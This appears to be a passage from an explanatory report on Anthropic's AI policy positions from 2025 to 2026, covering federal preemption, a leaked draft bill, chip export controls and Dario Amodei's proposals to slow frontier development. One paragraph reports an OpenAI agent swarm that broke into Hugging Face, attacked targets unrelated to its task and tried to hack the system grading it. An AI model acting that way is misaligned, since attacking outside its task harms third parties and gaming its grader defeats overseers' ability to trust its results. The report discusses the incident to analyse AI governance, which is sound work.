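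| Outside review | Yearly audits from 2026 | None | Review by at least one qualified independent evaluator |
| Power to stop a model | Attorney general could ask a court for an order | None | Government could block or deter its deployment |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | A share of global revenue, rising with repeat violations |

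The government could use its blocking power only against four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Dario also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes federal preemption of state law unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework. Even then, states would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and consumer protection. A year earlier, Dario had asked for much less in return for preemption.

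The company also supported tougher state bills. Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reports that Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 requiring outside safety audits, with public support from Anthropic and OpenAI. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with its large competitors over the proposal.

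### The leaked draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). California instead uses the same numbers to determine which risks companies must plan for and disclose.

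To block a model, the Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

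An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, but the draft was weaker in at least two ways. The framework calls for qualified evaluators and official standards for them, while the draft let evaluators certify themselves and never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards. Its preemption was also broader than the "surgical" preemption the company had promised. Hashim credits the draft, though, with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

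Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the preemption language and said the company was open to reconsidering the risk thresholds. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him defending the courts' role as a guard against abuse. He also said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported preemption only in exchange for a "very strong federal standard". That is hard to reconcile with Dario's 2025 article, in which he would have accepted a disclosure rule.

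In his December post, Dario takes responsibility for the draft and agrees that its preemption was too broad. He says he had not read it, because the company meant it as an early contribution to a longer process and not as a complete bill. He still defends the general idea of making the government justify its decisions, for example in court. He argues that agencies that can block models at will may work less carefully and approve more of them.

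Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward, because some AI disasters can't be undone. The Food and Drug Administration is an awkward example for Dario's argument, since it can refuse a drug without asking a court first, and he complains in his June essay that the agency is too skeptical. A strict agency seems to need a disciplined procedure more than a judge's permission in advance.

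### A federal floor

Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Dario published his next proposal on 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, including mandatory audits and limits on the speed of AI development. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Dario adds that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

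The essay also says that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Dario doesn't think liability is enough by itself.

This moved him close to the safety groups that had criticized the company. In September, a coalition including Encode and Consumer Reports had sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), asking for strong federal minimum standards that states could still add to. Dario says Anthropic proposed its June framework without outside pressure, before any other large AI company supported blocking releases. The November position is less clearly voluntary, because it came six weeks after the leak and four weeks after midterm elections in which AI was a major concern.

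Three bills were before Congress in early December, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
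- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Dario names none of them in his December post. He says Anthropic will support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, depending on how well the bills match the November principles.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting that test because it is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Its liability rules could still be a problem for Anthropic. Hashim and his coauthors say developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability might apply even to a developer that had taken reasonable care. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement seems harder to reconcile with Anthropic's positions, given how much Dario worries about officials having arbitrary power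 over releases.

### Money on both sides

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group run by former members of Congress from both parties that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Some of the group's first ads backed Blackburn, who had led the Senate effort to remove the moratorium. The $20 million came from the company, not from Dario or Daniela personally.

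Public First Action's main opponent, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favors a single national AI policy over separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Meta put another $65 million into its own political groups for state races. Together, Leading the Future and Meta's groups had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave Public First Action, which also has other donors.

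### Who bears the cost

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks claimed that Anthropic was frightening states into passing laws that hurt startups.

Dario replied a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

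He is right about SB 53, because a startup small enough to struggle with the paperwork almost never trains a model above the threshold, and if it did, it would have to do little more than publish a report. SB 1047 also applied directly only to developers that could spend $100 million on training one model, or $10 million on modifying one. Most state AI bills deal with other matters, such as deepfakes and hiring software, which Anthropic's proposals for frontier models don't cover.

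SB 53 gave Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. Anthropic's safety plan had been public since 2023, so the law required little new work from it and more from companies that had disclosed less. The June 2026 framework would also apply in full to some newcomers, since it would cover any company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, even one with no revenue. An audit would still cost little compared with a budget of that size.

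Anthropic's requests for weaker rules are better evidence of self-interest. Its 2024 amendments reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, and its 2026 draft made dangerous models harder to block. Whatever its reasons, both would have lowered the legal risk for companies like Anthropic. Dario asks critics not to dismiss such positions automatically, since the company learns how rules can backfire by training and releasing models. Anthropic has also supported costly requirements that its competitors resisted, most clearly in Massachusetts, where it would have to pay for an outside assessment three times a year.

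## Chip export controls and the call to slow AI development

Dario has long wanted to slow AI development in China by denying it advanced chips. Since September 2026 he has also wanted American companies to slow down. He treats the two slowdowns as parts of one plan, in which a lead over China gives democracies time to be careful.

### Why cheaper training didn't change his mind

The United States uses export controls, government limits on selling goods abroad, to keep the best AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have shown that these controls didn't work. Its V3 model came close to the leading American ones on some tasks, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at about $6 million. The company then released a reasoning model, R1, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%.

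Dario replied within days, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025), that cheaper training made the controls more important. Suppose a $10 million model can solve 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model can solve 60%. If engineers halve costs, a company could get the 40% model for $5 million. In practice, it spends the full $10 million or more on a better model, because a more capable system is worth so much. Each chip then produces more intelligence, so a country with more chips gains more from the same discovery.

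He also thought DeepSeek's savings were ordinary. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3's $6 million was roughly on trend. That figure covered only one training run, while DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion.

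Dario expected powerful AI to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have that many chips. China's own chips were too weak, so it would need American ones, and he thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. If China got the chips anyway, it might take the lead by concentrating on military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least temporarily, and perhaps for much longer, because AI systems can help build better ones.

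One gap in this argument is that a company can train on chips it doesn't own. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. US law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so the companies didn't need to smuggle chips.

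### From testimony to chip bills

Anthropic made the same case to Congress in June 2025, when Jack Clark, another of its founders, testified before a House committee. In his testimony, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (Clark, 2025), he urged the committee to strengthen the controls. He added that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" because the United States also had to make AI safe.

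Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, went further that December in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under US control that could let China catch up. The best American chip designs were about four times as capable as China's, and manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He considered the tools even more valuable than the chips because a country that has them can keep making chips.

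Chhabra asked the government not to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best, to China. Six days later, President Trump said he would allow the sales.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the loopholes remain open, and China is only a few months behind, uses AI more widely at home and sells cheap systems across much of the world. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips and tools, and action against distillation, in which Chinese companies use fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

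Dario backed three bills in his November essay, according to Mowshowitz, who also supports them. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration was already withholding those chips in late 2025, so the bill would mainly prevent it from reversing that policy. The Chip Security Act is meant to make smuggled chips easier to trace, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

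In July, lawmakers moved to add all three to the annual defense bill, and China's government objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, though Congress still had to pass the bill.

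### The case against controls

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. That January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had similarly argued that Chinese engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently, so controls may speed up China's progress while reducing American companies' sales.

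Anthropic answers that China began spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls and has still achieved little. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Developing more efficient methods also takes chips, because researchers find those methods by running experiments. Chhabra adds that selling chips to China won't keep it dependent on American technology, because its government will buy them only until it can replace them.

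Estimates of America's lead don't fit either side's case well. In January 2025 Dario estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was 7 to 10 months behind American models, and that June Clark estimated that R1 was about 6 months behind. In November 2026 Dario wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. These estimates are based on different measures, but they don't suggest that the lead has grown much in nearly two years of controls, or that the controls have helped China catch up.

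Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation. That may well be right, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can attribute a small lead to loopholes and a large one to the controls. The better evidence comes from executives at Chinese AI companies, who say a chip shortage is holding them back and have little reason to help Washington by saying so. Huang and Dario both have money at stake, because the controls deprive Nvidia of customers and protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals.

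### Why he called for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He calls this "pacing", and it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He gives two reasons for changing his mind.

The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Dario writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later supported part of this claim. After Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according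 to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Dario worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

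When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Dario Amodei saw little point in a slowdown because he didn't know what researchers would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the behavior researchers need to understand, so he now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

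The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers who work inside the company, access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, since competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.
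3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That commitment binds the company, although *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes Dario as writing in a personal capacity. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that his company was considering slowing down.

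### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

The sequel of 30 November turns this plan into an outline for legislation. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei writes. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
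- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

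The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. Dario points out that AI companies have used AI in their research for years, often for dull jobs such as filtering data. But a model could also build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to try. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, would separate these two uses and give researchers time to study each new model before it helped make the next.

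The last principle replaces September's alternative of limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Dario now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers the limit on computing power. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that anyone can yet assess risk well enough to avoid disputed judgments about what to block. Regulators can measure computing power much more easily than safety.

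Anthropic has already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

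Dario calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay these by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the six-week delay would matter least, although it drew the most headlines.

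The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly doesn't help and the driver has to stop. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

### Whether a lead can pay for caution

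The size of the American lead links export controls to the call to slow AI development. In its May paper, Anthropic argued that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure.

The current American lead over China is too short for the slowdown Dario describes. He wants perhaps an extra year or two, but American companies are rarely more than a year ahead, so China would catch up if it kept its pace. The plan therefore depends on slowing China as well, by agreement or by controls tight enough to produce the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says, slower American releases would help by slowing them too.

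Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any likely American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Other critics object to the contest itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an American attempt to gain an overwhelming advantage. China might well race harder. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar complaint about Amodei's June essay, in which democracies wall themselves off from autocracies. Export controls have not ruled out cooperation so far. In September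 the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this requires far less of either country than a slowdown would.

Dario's own argument also contains a tension. In 2025 he hoped a temporary American lead would become lasting because AI would help build better AI, and Anthropic was still counting on this in May 2026. By September he was warning that the same process should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Slowing AI development would weaken one of the main ways a lead could grow, so the lead would depend more on chip controls.

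A lead over China would not end the race among American companies, which Dario says are rarely more than a few months apart. Only an agreement or a law covering all of them could end it. On the day the November essay came out, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. OpenAI has also proposed shared limits, but Parekh points out that its proposal, unlike Dario's, gives the government no role in enforcing them.

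### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, believes Dario is sincere but objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that bank supervisors, on whom Dario models his embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also argues that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

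Karpf somewhat overstates Dario's faith in self-regulation, since the September essay already included a call for governments to require evaluators at other companies. The November principles go further and would let the government stop a training run. They don't solve the problem of pay, though, and until Congress acts, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up shows that invited reviewers can publish uncomfortable results, but not that they can make a company act on them.

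Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy. Dario calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Dario admits that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to copy them isn't worth speeding up the field. He also notes that Dario concedes the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for Anthropic to stay at the front.

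Anthropic has sometimes taken positions that cost it business. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using Claude anywhere in the world, which Chhabra said put national security ahead of near-term profit. The ban also denies help to potential competitors. The commercial benefit was less clear in a February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April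 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.
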